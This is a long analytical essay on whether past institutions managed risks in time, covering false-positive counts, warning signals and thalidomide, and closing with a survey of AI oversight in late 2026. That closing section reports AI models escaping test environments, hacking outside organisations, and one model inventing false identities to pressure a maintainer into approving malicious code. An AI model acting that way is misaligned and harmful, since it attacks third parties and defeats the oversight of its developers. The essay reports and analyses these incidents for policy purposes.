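| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
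| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Besides saccharin, they accepted food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight and the American swine flu campaign of 1976. Irradiation kills germs in food. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and approved no new uses until the 1980s. A World Health Organization review in 1981 and several later ones found irradiated food safe to eat. The blight, a fungal disease, devastated American corn in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected another disaster in 1971 and had farmers plant more corn, but the disease did far less damage that year, probably because of the weather.

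The swine flu campaign began with an outbreak at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. In February 1976 the CDC identified an influenza virus there that resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reports that by March investigators knew of one death, thirteen sick men and up to 500 infected recruits, all at Fort Dix. Experts expected a new pandemic about once a decade, and manufacturers needed a quick decision because they grew vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. One adviser wanted to stockpile the vaccine until the virus spread. David Sencer, the CDC's director, recommended vaccinating the whole population immediately, and President Ford agreed. The campaign reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. The pandemic never came, but some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve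 disease that can cause paralysis, and officials halted the campaign on 16 December. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* puts the final number of Guillain-Barré cases at more than 450.

Sencer and Millar (2006) still defended the decision in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, arguing that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. Sencer was not a neutral judge, since he had lost his job over the campaign, but a rough calculation gives him some support. The campaign and the lawsuits that followed cost about $225 million, while the 1968 influenza pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the campaign was worth its cost at any chance of a pandemic above about 12%. Nobody in March 1976 could say whether the chance was that high. But the calculation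 leaves out the suffering that the vaccine caused. Stockpiling the vaccine would have avoided that suffering, at the risk of starting vaccination too late.

Swine flu and the corn blight therefore differ from saccharin and irradiation, which later research largely cleared. In 1976 a pandemic was possible but did not happen. When officials prepare for harms that each have a 10% chance of happening, nine out of ten will not happen, even if the officials judge every case perfectly. On a strict reading, only two of the four, saccharin and irradiation, were risks that later proved not to exist.

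### Real, false or uncertain

The risk analyst Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of counting but objected to how Hansen and colleagues had done it. He argued that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said they had mistaken deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions for true values, and ambiguous statistical associations for proof of cause. He also objected that they had treated the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that feared dioxin risks were real. Cox wrote that researchers using such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why Hansen and colleagues found so few false positives.

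Hansen and colleagues published a reply the same year. In their later chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that the sorting is partly subjective and that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They remain confident in the main result because they examined so many cases. But Cox's complaint was that the criteria are biased in the same direction in each case, and a large number of cases does not correct for that.

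Hansen and Tickner's list gives both sides some support. It includes second-hand smoke, air pollution and damage to the ozone layer among the real risks, and these were clearly not false alarms. But it also includes monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that the US Food and Drug Administration considers generally safe. The standard of proof also favours a low count of false positives, because showing that something is harmless is much harder than showing that it might be harmful. They mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

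They were more lenient about irradiation, which they accepted as a false positive only for consumers' health, setting aside possible dangers to workers. They rejected other cases because critics had looked at only one part of the risk.

The share of false positives depends heavily on which cases go into the denominator.

| Cases counted | False positives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All alleged false positives | 4 of 88 | 5% |
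| All except the alarms that led to no regulation | 4 of 77 | 5% |
| Only those judged either real or false | 4 of 32 | 13% |
| The same, if half of the "real" risks are in fact uncertain | 4 of 18 | 22% |
| Real, false and uncertain risks, if every uncertain one proves false | 36 of 64 | 56% |

The last row is an extreme case in which every uncertain risk is imaginary and regulators acted on all of them. But even the lower figures are shares of complaints about overregulation. To estimate how often precautionary rules turn out to be unnecessary, a researcher would need a list of such rules, including the many that nobody complained about.

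Hansen and colleagues went further in 2007, concluding that concerns about false positives are not a reasonable argument against applying the precautionary principle. Their count cannot support that conclusion, or the 2013 chapter's claim that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, because the agency went looking for false negatives and never tested them as strictly as the false positives. The chapter also suggests that regulators notice overregulation quickly, but the saccharin warning stayed in place in the United States for 23 years.

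Even if Cox's objection is right, a narrower conclusion holds: people who complain about overregulation often cite cases in which the danger was real, the evidence is still unsettled, or no regulator acted. Claims that a past scare "turned out to be nothing" are therefore worth checking.

### Thirty-one public warnings

A book by Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, uses something closer to a fair sample, because he did not choose cases by their outcomes. He took 31 health warnings from a 1977 study by Edward Lawless of public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971. They included fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, nuclear weapons tests and the contraceptive pill. Mazur used old cases so that scientists would have had decades to settle them. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were mistaken.

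That makes 58% of the warnings true. If the 31 were a random sample of similar controversies, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 74%. But the sample was not random, because Lawless collected disputes that became public. This left out dangers that a company or an agency fixed quietly and alarms that faded before a newspaper reported them.

Mazur also looked for early signs that distinguished true warnings from false ones. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings that came on their own were also more likely to be true than those that came amid a wave of other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference, and warnings that journalists or campaigners had hyped were right about as often as the rest.

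An outsider could use these signs on the day a warning appears. But they come from only 31 cases, and each comparison splits those cases into smaller groups. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because scientists usually decide which warnings were valid, and they may be more willing to confirm a warning that began with other scientists. Rachel Carson's 1962 warning about DDT in *Silent Spring* would have done badly on both signs, even though DDT did serious harm to wildlife. She was writing as a citizen, and her readers remembered a false alarm about cranberries and a true one about thalidomide.

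Hansen and Tickner also seem to have disagreed with Mazur about some hazards. They cite his book for seven of the 88 alleged false positives on their list, but accepted none of the seven as false positives. Some of the difference arises because they required that a regulator had acted, and Mazur did not. But they also classed mercury in fish as a real risk, which that rule cannot explain.

### Two searches with AI in mind

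Researchers worried about AI have made smaller searches of their own. In 2013 MIRI asked Jonah Sinick how well policymakers had handled past events that resembled the future invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. Sinick compared several cases with six features that AGI might have:

1. It may become a major threat at a time that is hard to predict.
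2. The world will have had very little experience with it.
3. A good outcome may require difficult cooperation between countries.
4. Good preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

Few of the cases matched well. Sinick thought climate change posed too little threat to policymakers themselves. He also thought too little was at stake with geomagnetic storms, which are caused by bursts of solar activity and can damage power grids. The highest estimate he found implied losses of $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion. International cooperation succeeded in eradicating smallpox, but the disease had been familiar for thousands of years. Sinick looked only briefly at CFCs,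 cyberwarfare and the Cuban missile crisis.

That left the financial crisis, which he called a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers will handle AI successfully. Choosing cases by their features is better than choosing them because they ended in disaster, but it left Sinick with one failure and no comparable success. His account of the crisis relied on a single book by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. He argued that officials had ignored Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing, although her questions in 1998 were mostly about other things. His other main point was that some risks belonged to no agency, so everyone could assume they were somebody else's job. That point holds up better, since GAO had documented such a gap in 1994. MIRI itself said the project was too preliminary for confident conclusions.

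For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa looked for cases where people had tackled a severe, complex and new danger decades ahead, without widespread concern among scientists, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether the work was succeeding. He spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them on seven criteria, giving the most weight to how far ahead people had acted, then to how little feedback they had. For comparison, he also scored Asilomar and the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear chain reactions from reaching Germany.

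Korzekwa found no clear example, though he thought six cases deserved a closer look. Antibiotic resistance scored highest of these, with 7.1 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for Szilard and 5.7 for Asilomar. The score rested partly on his mistaken belief that the first resistant bacteria appeared more than twenty years after Alexander Fleming warned, in his 1945 Nobel lecture, that careless use of penicillin could make microbes resistant. Doctors were already reporting resistant bacteria in the 1940s. Errors like this are hard to avoid in half an hour, and Korzekwa gave wide margins of uncertainty for nearly all his scores.

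Korzekwa's most useful finding is that even people who seemed to be preparing without feedback usually had some. The Swiss army, for instance, could watch other countries' wars while it built fortifications in the Alps. He suggested that feedback may be so common that people preparing for advanced AI will get some too, or that AI may be a rare exception. The survey doesn't show which is right. It also measured how far-sighted people were, not whether their preparations worked, so the lack of a clear example is not evidence that early action fails.

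### What each count measures

| Count | How cases got onto the list | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| The European collections | Editors and advisers chose hazards, mostly ones that authorities handled late | How long delays can last and how they happen |
| 88 alleged false positives | Critics had called them overreactions | How many of those complaints meet a strict definition |
| 31 public warnings | They had caused public controversy | How often controversial warnings are true |
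| Sinick's comparisons | They seemed to resemble the arrival of AGI | Whether the closest precedents give reason to worry |
| AI Impacts' 20 leads | Searches, colleagues and a cash reward turned them up | Whether anyone clearly acted decades ahead without feedback |

None of these studies measures how often institutions manage a real risk in time, which someone deciding whether to defer would most like to know. Mazur's 58% is the easiest to mistake for that rate, but it counts true warnings, and a warning can be true even when an institution has managed the risk. The alarm over thalidomide was true, for example, but the American regulator had already kept the drug off the market.

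Mazur's count is equally consistent with institutions managing nine in ten real risks in time and with their managing only one in ten. If 58 of every 100 public warnings are true, about 6 of the 100 end in a failure to protect people at the higher rate, and about 52 do at the lower rate.

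## Signs visible in advance that an institution would fail

Without a reliable base rate, anyone deciding whether to defer has to look for clues in the case itself. A failure signal is a fact, visible at the decision date, that makes institutional failure more likely. Eight possible signals recur in the five case histories. The table codes them by what an outsider could have known at each date. "Hidden" means the problem existed but the public could not see it, and a dash means there was nothing yet to judge. For pandemics, the coding covers only Britain.

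| Failure signal | Asbestos 1931 | Asbestos 1964 | Ozone 1974 | Ozone 1984 | Recombinant DNA 1975 | Derivatives 1998 | Pandemics Oct 2019 | Pandemics Jan 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No single body in charge | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Data controlled by the regulated | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officials resisting inquiry | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
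| Important risks left out of scope | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules without enforcement | – | Yes | – | No | Partly | – | – | – |
| Findings of exercises or inquiries left undone | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | Hidden | Hidden |
| Harm delayed or spread thinly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| No cheap substitute | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
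| **Clear signals** | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| **Outcome** | False negative | False negative | Mixed | Managed in time | Little real risk | False negative | False negative | False negative |

Counting the signals would have misled people. Britain in January 2020 had only two clear ones, the same number as recombinant DNA in 1975. Ozone in 1984 had as many as asbestos in 1964, yet governments later managed the ozone risk in time. Several entries in the table are debatable, and anyone filling them in already knows how the cases ended. The signals are more useful when considered one at a time, with some idea of why each might lead to failure.

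### Capture and control of information

An agency that gets all its facts from the companies it oversees will tend to see a risk as they do. This kind of regulatory capture doesn't require bribery, though some officials may also hope for a job in the industry. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* gives the example of leaded petrol. Manufacturers had a near-monopoly on research into its safety from 1925 until the 1970s, and regulators had little independent evidence to check theirs against. Public money doesn't always fill such gaps. Over two decades the European Union spent €28.5 billion on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, but only about 3% of it went to research on possible hazards.

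Control of data by the regulated party is a warning sign that fits the derivatives case, in which only the dealers knew what they owed one another. It also fits British pandemic planning, if the government counts as the regulated party, since it held the only evidence on whether its own plans worked. Ozone is consistent with this too, because university chemists and government stations took the measurements and the outcome was good. Recombinant DNA does not fit, because the biologists had nearly all the information about their own experiments but published their doubts. A better test may be whether anybody outside the industry can collect the data independently.

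Officials may resist an inquiry because its answers could oblige them to act or expose earlier neglect. The derivatives dispute of 1998 is the only clear example among the five cases. Merewether and Price showed milder resistance in 1930, when they saw no "particular value" in counting everyone who breathed asbestos dust. Neither of the cases that ended well showed this sign. But officials can also have honest reasons to resist, as Rubin and Greenspan did when they worried about the legal status of existing contracts.

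### Gaps in responsibility

When several bodies share a risk, each can assume that another is dealing with it, as students did in an experiment when they heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. This happened with derivatives. Sometimes no body has the necessary power, and before 1987 no authority could limit CFCs worldwide. But having a single body in charge is weak reassurance, because one British department was clearly responsible for asbestos in factories and another for pandemic flu, and both failed.

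Important risks fell outside the rules at all eight dates, so such gaps cannot distinguish the institutions that failed from those that succeeded. But the gaps often showed where the harm would occur. The workers who insulated ships, AIG's derivatives dealer and a coronavirus pandemic were all outside the arrangements that people trusted. Officials tend to leave out whatever is hardest or most expensive to regulate. Nobody then collects data on it, so the lack of reported harm looks like evidence of safety.

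### Rules and findings without follow-up

A company has a financial reason to break a rule when doing so saves more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If dust control costs £10,000 a year, and a factory without it has a 5% chance each year of a £50,000 fine, the expected penalty is only £2,500 a year. The asbestos industry in 1964 fits this pattern, since there had been almost no prosecutions in three decades. The biologists of 1975 mostly obeyed weakly enforced rules, but they belonged to a small field in which colleagues would notice a breach.

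Agencies can often ignore findings with few consequences, because staff have other work and nobody outside may be checking. Unaddressed findings were an accurate warning sign for derivatives in 1998, when several of GAO's proposals were still pending. They were a misleading sign for ozone in 1984, because governments later acted despite the American delay in capping CFCs. Outsiders can use this sign only when findings are published, so they could not use it to judge Britain's pandemic exercises.

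### Weak incentives

Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies £2 million each and benefit a million people by £50 each. Society would gain £30 million overall, but the companies would probably lobby harder because each has far more at stake than any one citizen. Economists and political scientists call this a problem of concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. According to the European Environment Agency, businesses in virtually all its case studies thought it profitable to carry on with potentially harmful products, because society bore most of the damage.

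When harm is delayed, the imbalance gets worse because officials get no quick feedback on their mistakes. In three of the agency's cases, regulators acted promptly after only four to seven people developed an unusual cancer or damaged sperm. Asbestos fits this explanation well. But governments dealt with CFCs even though the harm was slow and worldwide, and Britain's government responded too slowly to Covid-19 in early 2020, when the harm was fast and easy to see.

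A cheap substitute weakens the case for delay, as it did when American manufacturers replaced CFCs in spray cans. But weak regulation may be why no substitute exists. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* argues that asbestos and CFCs were artificially cheap because their makers did not pay for the harm, and that the low prices discouraged work on alternatives. DuPont's on-and-off search for substitutes fits that argument. By 1964, mineral wool could replace asbestos in much insulation, but builders kept using asbestos for years.

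### Reassurance that meant little

Experts were involved in both the successes and the failures. The officials who opposed Born were as eminent in their field as the chemists studying ozone were in theirs, and the CDC had some of the world's best laboratories when it sent out faulty test kits. Confidence was not a reliable sign of success either. Hancock was confident in Britain's plans, while the biologists at Asilomar said openly that they were guessing.

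High ratings in two very different settings did not account for the weaknesses that later mattered. Britain ranked far above New Zealand for health security in 2019, and AIG had the top credit rating in 1998 and kept it until 2005.

A commitment to check the risk again was a better sign, since the Asilomar agreement and the Montreal Protocol both had one and Britain's asbestos regulations did not. But these are only two good outcomes, and in the Asilomar case there was little danger to begin with.

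### Thalidomide in three countries

Signs drawn from five cases will seem to explain those cases, so they need testing on others. Thalidomide is a useful test because three governments faced the same drug at about the same time.

In September 1960 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looked unimpressive. In an oral history for the FDA, Frances Kelsey recalled that it had only twelve or thirteen medical officers reviewing new drugs, some of them half-time, and that many left for drug companies. Kelsey had spent three years on a fellowship funded by a drug company. She had been at the agency for a month when her supervisors gave her the thalidomide application, because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review. Approval was automatic unless the FDA objected within 60 days.

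All the safety evidence came from the manufacturer, Merrell, but Kelsey and her colleagues had the power to reject it. A chemist, a pharmacologist and Kelsey each found problems. Many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than studies. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients taking the drug, which Merrell had not mentioned to her. She reasoned that a drug that could harm an adult's nerves within months might also harm a fetus, and asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy.

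No British body had the legal power to demand answers to the same questions. In a June 1962 parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1962), a health minister, Edith Pitt, said that manufacturers decided how much safety testing a drug needed. Requiring tests of all new drugs would have taken a new law. When an MP asked how many women in the British trials of thalidomide had been pregnant, she had no figures. Another MP praised the industry's controls and said there was "no doubt" that American regulators would clear the drug. By then its British manufacturer had withdrawn it because of the birth defects.

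*A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* dates Britain's new licensing system to 1971. Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn (2021) explain in *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* that West Germany also lacked effective drug laws. About 5,000 children were born there with injuries from thalidomide, out of at least 10,000 worldwide.

The lack of a responsible body was a poor predictor of failure in the five original cases, but it correctly distinguished Britain and West Germany, which had no such body and failed, from the United States, which had one and did not. Two other signs, reliance on the company's data and close ties between staff and industry, wrongly suggested that the FDA would make a bad decision.

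American oversight did fail where the rules had a gap. Merrell could distribute an unapproved drug for trials without telling the FDA how widely. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that more than 1,200 doctors gave thalidomide to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with deformities.

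### Mad cows, computers and asteroids

Vets identified mad cow disease in British cattle in late 1986. By the end of 1989 a single ministry was clearly in charge, but it was also responsible for promoting farming and held most of the data. In 1988 it had banned feeding the remains of cattle and sheep to cattle, but farmers could still give them to pigs and poultry. Feed mills handled both kinds of feed, and more than 40,000 cattle born after the ban caught the disease.

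In 1996 ministers announced a probable link between BSE in cattle and a fatal brain disease in people, which has since killed 178 people in Britain. A public inquiry under Lord Phillips later found that the government's measures were sensible but often late or badly enforced. The failure was partial, because a ban on using cattle remains in cattle feed eventually ended the epidemic, and a ban on eating the riskiest parts of cattle probably saved lives.

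The signals were much less accurate for the year 2000 computer problem. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. At the start of 1998, nobody was in overall charge, companies reported on their own progress, many public agencies were behind schedule, and there was no cheap alternative to checking the code. These four signals pointed to failure, but very little went wrong. It probably helped that everyone knew when the losses would come and that most companies would have to bear their own.

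Part of the danger may also have been exaggerated, since Italy did much less than the United States and had few problems too. But the fault was real, and it caused a hospital computer in Sheffield to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

A large asteroid impact is so unlikely in any one year that politicians have little reason to spend money preparing for one. Yet in 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and it succeeded only slightly late. The search was cheap, and one agency was responsible for it. In 2005 Congress extended the search to asteroids 140 metres wide, which could destroy a city, with a deadline of 2020. Congress did not provide enough money, and by the deadline astronomers had found fewer than half of them.

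| Case and date | Signals that were right | Signals that misled |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, United States, 1960 | Drug trials left out of scope | Data controlled by the manufacturer |
| Thalidomide, Britain and West Germany, 1960 | No body in charge; data controlled by the manufacturer | Substitutes were available |
| Mad cow disease, 1989 | Pig and poultry feed left out; slow harm; data held by a ministry with a stake in farming | One ministry in charge; other protein feeds available |
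| Year 2000 problem, 1998 | Harm due on a known date | No body in charge; self-reported data; unfinished work; no cheap substitute |
| Asteroids, 1998 | One agency in charge; cheap search; smaller asteroids left out | Harm rare and spread thinly |

The most useful of the eight signals appears to be that an institution has left important risks out of its scope, provided that people use it to find the weak point and not to predict total failure. Failure to act on findings ranks second because outsiders can check for it, although it gave false alarms about ozone and the year 2000 computer problem. Resistance to inquiry may be just as informative, but there is only one clear example of it. The lack of a cheap substitute was the least useful signal.

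A handful of cases can rank the signals only roughly. If a coin toss had decided whether each of the eight signals was present in each case, there would still be about a 22% chance that at least one matched the outcomes of all five original cases (1 − (31/32)⁸ ≈ 0.22). None of the eight matched all five, and one more case could change their order.

### Clarke and Eddy's checklist

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, who also served on the National Security Council, tried to solve a related problem in their 2017 book *Warnings*. They wanted to identify "Cassandras", experts whose accurate warnings go unheeded, before disaster strikes. Garber (2017), in *Warnings*, a review of the book, counts 24 factors in their checklist, which they call the Cassandra Coefficient. They group the factors under four headings:

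- **The warning.** Has anything like it happened before? Is it complex, or so outlandish that people laugh?
- **The decision-makers.** Is anyone clearly responsible? Do they understand the evidence, and does it conflict with their plans?
- **The Cassandra.** Is this a recognised expert who relies on data and feels a personal duty to speak?
- **The critics.** Do they dispute the data or reject the warning out of hand? Do they have money at stake?

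The checklist mixes up whether leaders will ignore a warning with whether the warning is true. Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017) describes it as a way to assess the risk of a warning being ignored, while Clarke told Big Think that it helps to tell "who's right and who's Chicken Little". An unprecedented danger and an abrasive messenger may explain why people ignore a true warning, but many false warnings also involve both. The emphasis on expertise has better support, since Mazur found that warnings from scientists at recognised institutions were more often true.

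Clarke and Eddy also chose past cases in which the warning had proved right. In The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke explains that they began by noticing how often, after a disaster, investigators find an expert who saw it coming. A reader replied that someone who forecast a crash in every major city would be right a few times. If 100 forecasters each have a 3% chance of being right by luck, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be right. The book's seven past cases cannot show how many equally qualified people gave similar warnings and were wrong.

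Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, written by a professional investor, raises the same objection. One of the book's heroes predicted Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, but the reviewer ignores most such warnings because thousands of similarly competent people give them about one company or another. He also applied the checklist to another of the book's cases, the fraudster Bernard Madoff. He rated the person giving the warning high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and critics low, which would have made the case a fairly low priority. Clarke and Eddy might have scored it differently, but a useful test should give careful readers similar answers.

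The people in the book who gave warnings were not always ignored, as Mal Warwick on Books points out. Clarke told Big Think that people giggle when asked about asteroids, yet NASA had already found most of the largest ones. At one Japanese nuclear site, someone took a tsunami warning seriously and built adequate protection. Comparing more successes like that with the failures could have shown which factors matter, but Bayesian Investor found little in the book to explain the difference, except that the messenger was more confident.

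Clarke and Eddy endorsed seven warnings about the future, and their record after nine years is mixed.

| Warning in 2017 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pandemics | Came true within three years |
| Rapid sea-level rise | Far behind the pace that Clarke suggested |
| Nuclear winter | Untested, because there has been no nuclear war |
| Asteroid impact | No city hit; NASA changed an asteroid's orbit in a 2022 test |
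| Artificial intelligence | Very rapid progress, but no catastrophe |
| Internet of Things | Frequent attacks through connected devices, but no catastrophe |
| Gene editing | First gene-edited babies in 2018, but no wider disaster |

The pandemic warning was right and important, but it was also a fairly safe prediction. The world had four influenza pandemics in the century before the book, which implies about a 30% chance of one in any nine-year period. Most of the other warnings had no date, so they cannot yet count as wrong.

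Clarke's sea-level forecast is easier to check. *Why we should welcome warnings*, in MIT News, reports that he said in 2017 that seas could rise by six to nine metres by 2050 or 2075. Even six metres by 2075 would require an average rise of about ten centimetres a year. The recent rate is roughly half a centimetre, so melting ice would have to speed it up about twentyfold. Clarke was relying on the climate scientist James Hansen, and told Big Think that Hansen's critics never say his data are wrong. The critics objected to how Hansen got from his data to his forecast, and the checklist gave Clarke little reason to question that step.

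## AI oversight at the end of 2026

Unlike the five case histories, the oversight of advanced AI has no known outcome yet, so anyone judging it in the first week of December 2026 is in much the same position as someone reading Britain's new asbestos rules in 1931.

The European Commission enforces the European Union's AI Act. The United States relies mostly on a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies, alongside laws in California and New York. The American and British governments each run an institute that tests AI models, and some companies let outside researchers examine their internal data.

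### Familiar harms and loss of control

Many of the harms people do with AI are old, such as fraud, discrimination and faked sexual images. Victims notice them and complain, agencies have dealt with them before, and existing laws often apply. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images linked to its AI tool Grok appeared there. The Commission used a law on online platforms instead of the AI Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Since 2 December, the EU has banned AI systems that generate such images without consent.

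It is reasonable to assume that somebody is working to address harms like these, but not that they will finish soon. The amendments that introduced the ban also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Loss of control is a different kind of danger, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot reliably stop or correct the systems. Its worst forms are hypothetical, and experts disagree about how likely they are. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, believes there is more than a 10% chance that AI will threaten humanity's survival within ten years, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

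Small-scale incidents have already happened. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Police and courts know how to deal with a person who hacks a company, but in these cases the intruder was a system that its own developer was testing. Officials' reassurances about faked images do not address that problem.

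### What the overseers know

Governments know that AI systems might escape control. Under the American accord, companies are to introduce controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026). In Europe, a company that knows it is building one of the most advanced models must tell the European Commission, and must assess and reduce the large-scale risks the model poses. The Commission says its AI Office has received information from developers and discussed their safety practices with them since August 2025.

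Officials know much less about particular models and incidents. In October the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the summer's breaches, including whether any victims were in the EU. In January an MP asked which companies had given Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

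Companies also use new models internally before releasing them. Seikouri's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* points out that a model may already be helping to build its successor while outsiders are still studying the previous one. The Commission's notification rule should reveal that such a model exists, but not necessarily how the company is using it.

### Legal powers

| Body | What it can require | Main limit |
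|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, access to models and corrective steps | The AI Act exempts research |
| White House task force | Nothing under the accord | Depends on six companies keeping their promises |
| California | Published safety plans and incident reports | Covers only models trained with very large amounts of computing |
| New York | Similar duties from 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |
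| American and British testing institutes | Nothing | Companies choose which models to submit |

The Commission has by far the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm site WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also restrict access to the European market. The Next Web reported when these powers took effect that they apply wherever the developer is based, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

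It is less clear whether the powers cover the summer's breaches. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. People familiar with the plan said the breaches might count as failures of risk assessment. But both happened during testing, and lawyers had already questioned whether the Act covers testing, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

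The federal government has mainly asked companies to cooperate. An executive order signed in June set up a process for them to voluntarily share their most advanced cyber models with the government, Newsday reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord that followed in September. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force responsible for the accord. The task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

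The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to these, according to The Next Web's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026):

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

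The accord is nonbinding, as Semafor noted in a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company will hire its own auditor, and none of these commitments requires it to publish the auditor's findings.

State law is firmer but narrower. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, which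 sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Neither law requires a company to get approval before training or releasing a model. A limit based on computing operations is easy to apply, but a company with more efficient methods could build an equally capable model without reaching it. The state laws also face federal opposition, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

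Britain depends on the goodwill of AI companies for access to their models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to the AI Security Institute. It also reports British fears that only the US government would get to review the most advanced systems. The institute's tests are still useful, but they can find dangerous behaviour only in models the institute receives. During one test, Anthropic says, the model Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code.

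### Staff and information

The whole AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission's website, and many of them worked on subjects other than the most advanced models. The think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The British institute gave its 2025 budget as £66 million a year. Congress set aside up to $10 million in the 2024 spending law for the institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These figures are old, and the current ones may be quite different.

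Private evaluators do some of the work that governments lack the staff or access to do. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models and studies the companies that make them. Its most detailed study of a single company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research could leave less time to find dangerous behaviour in each new model.

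METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed employees about fifteen times and saw internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but neither requested nor received access to those models. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's AI for free.

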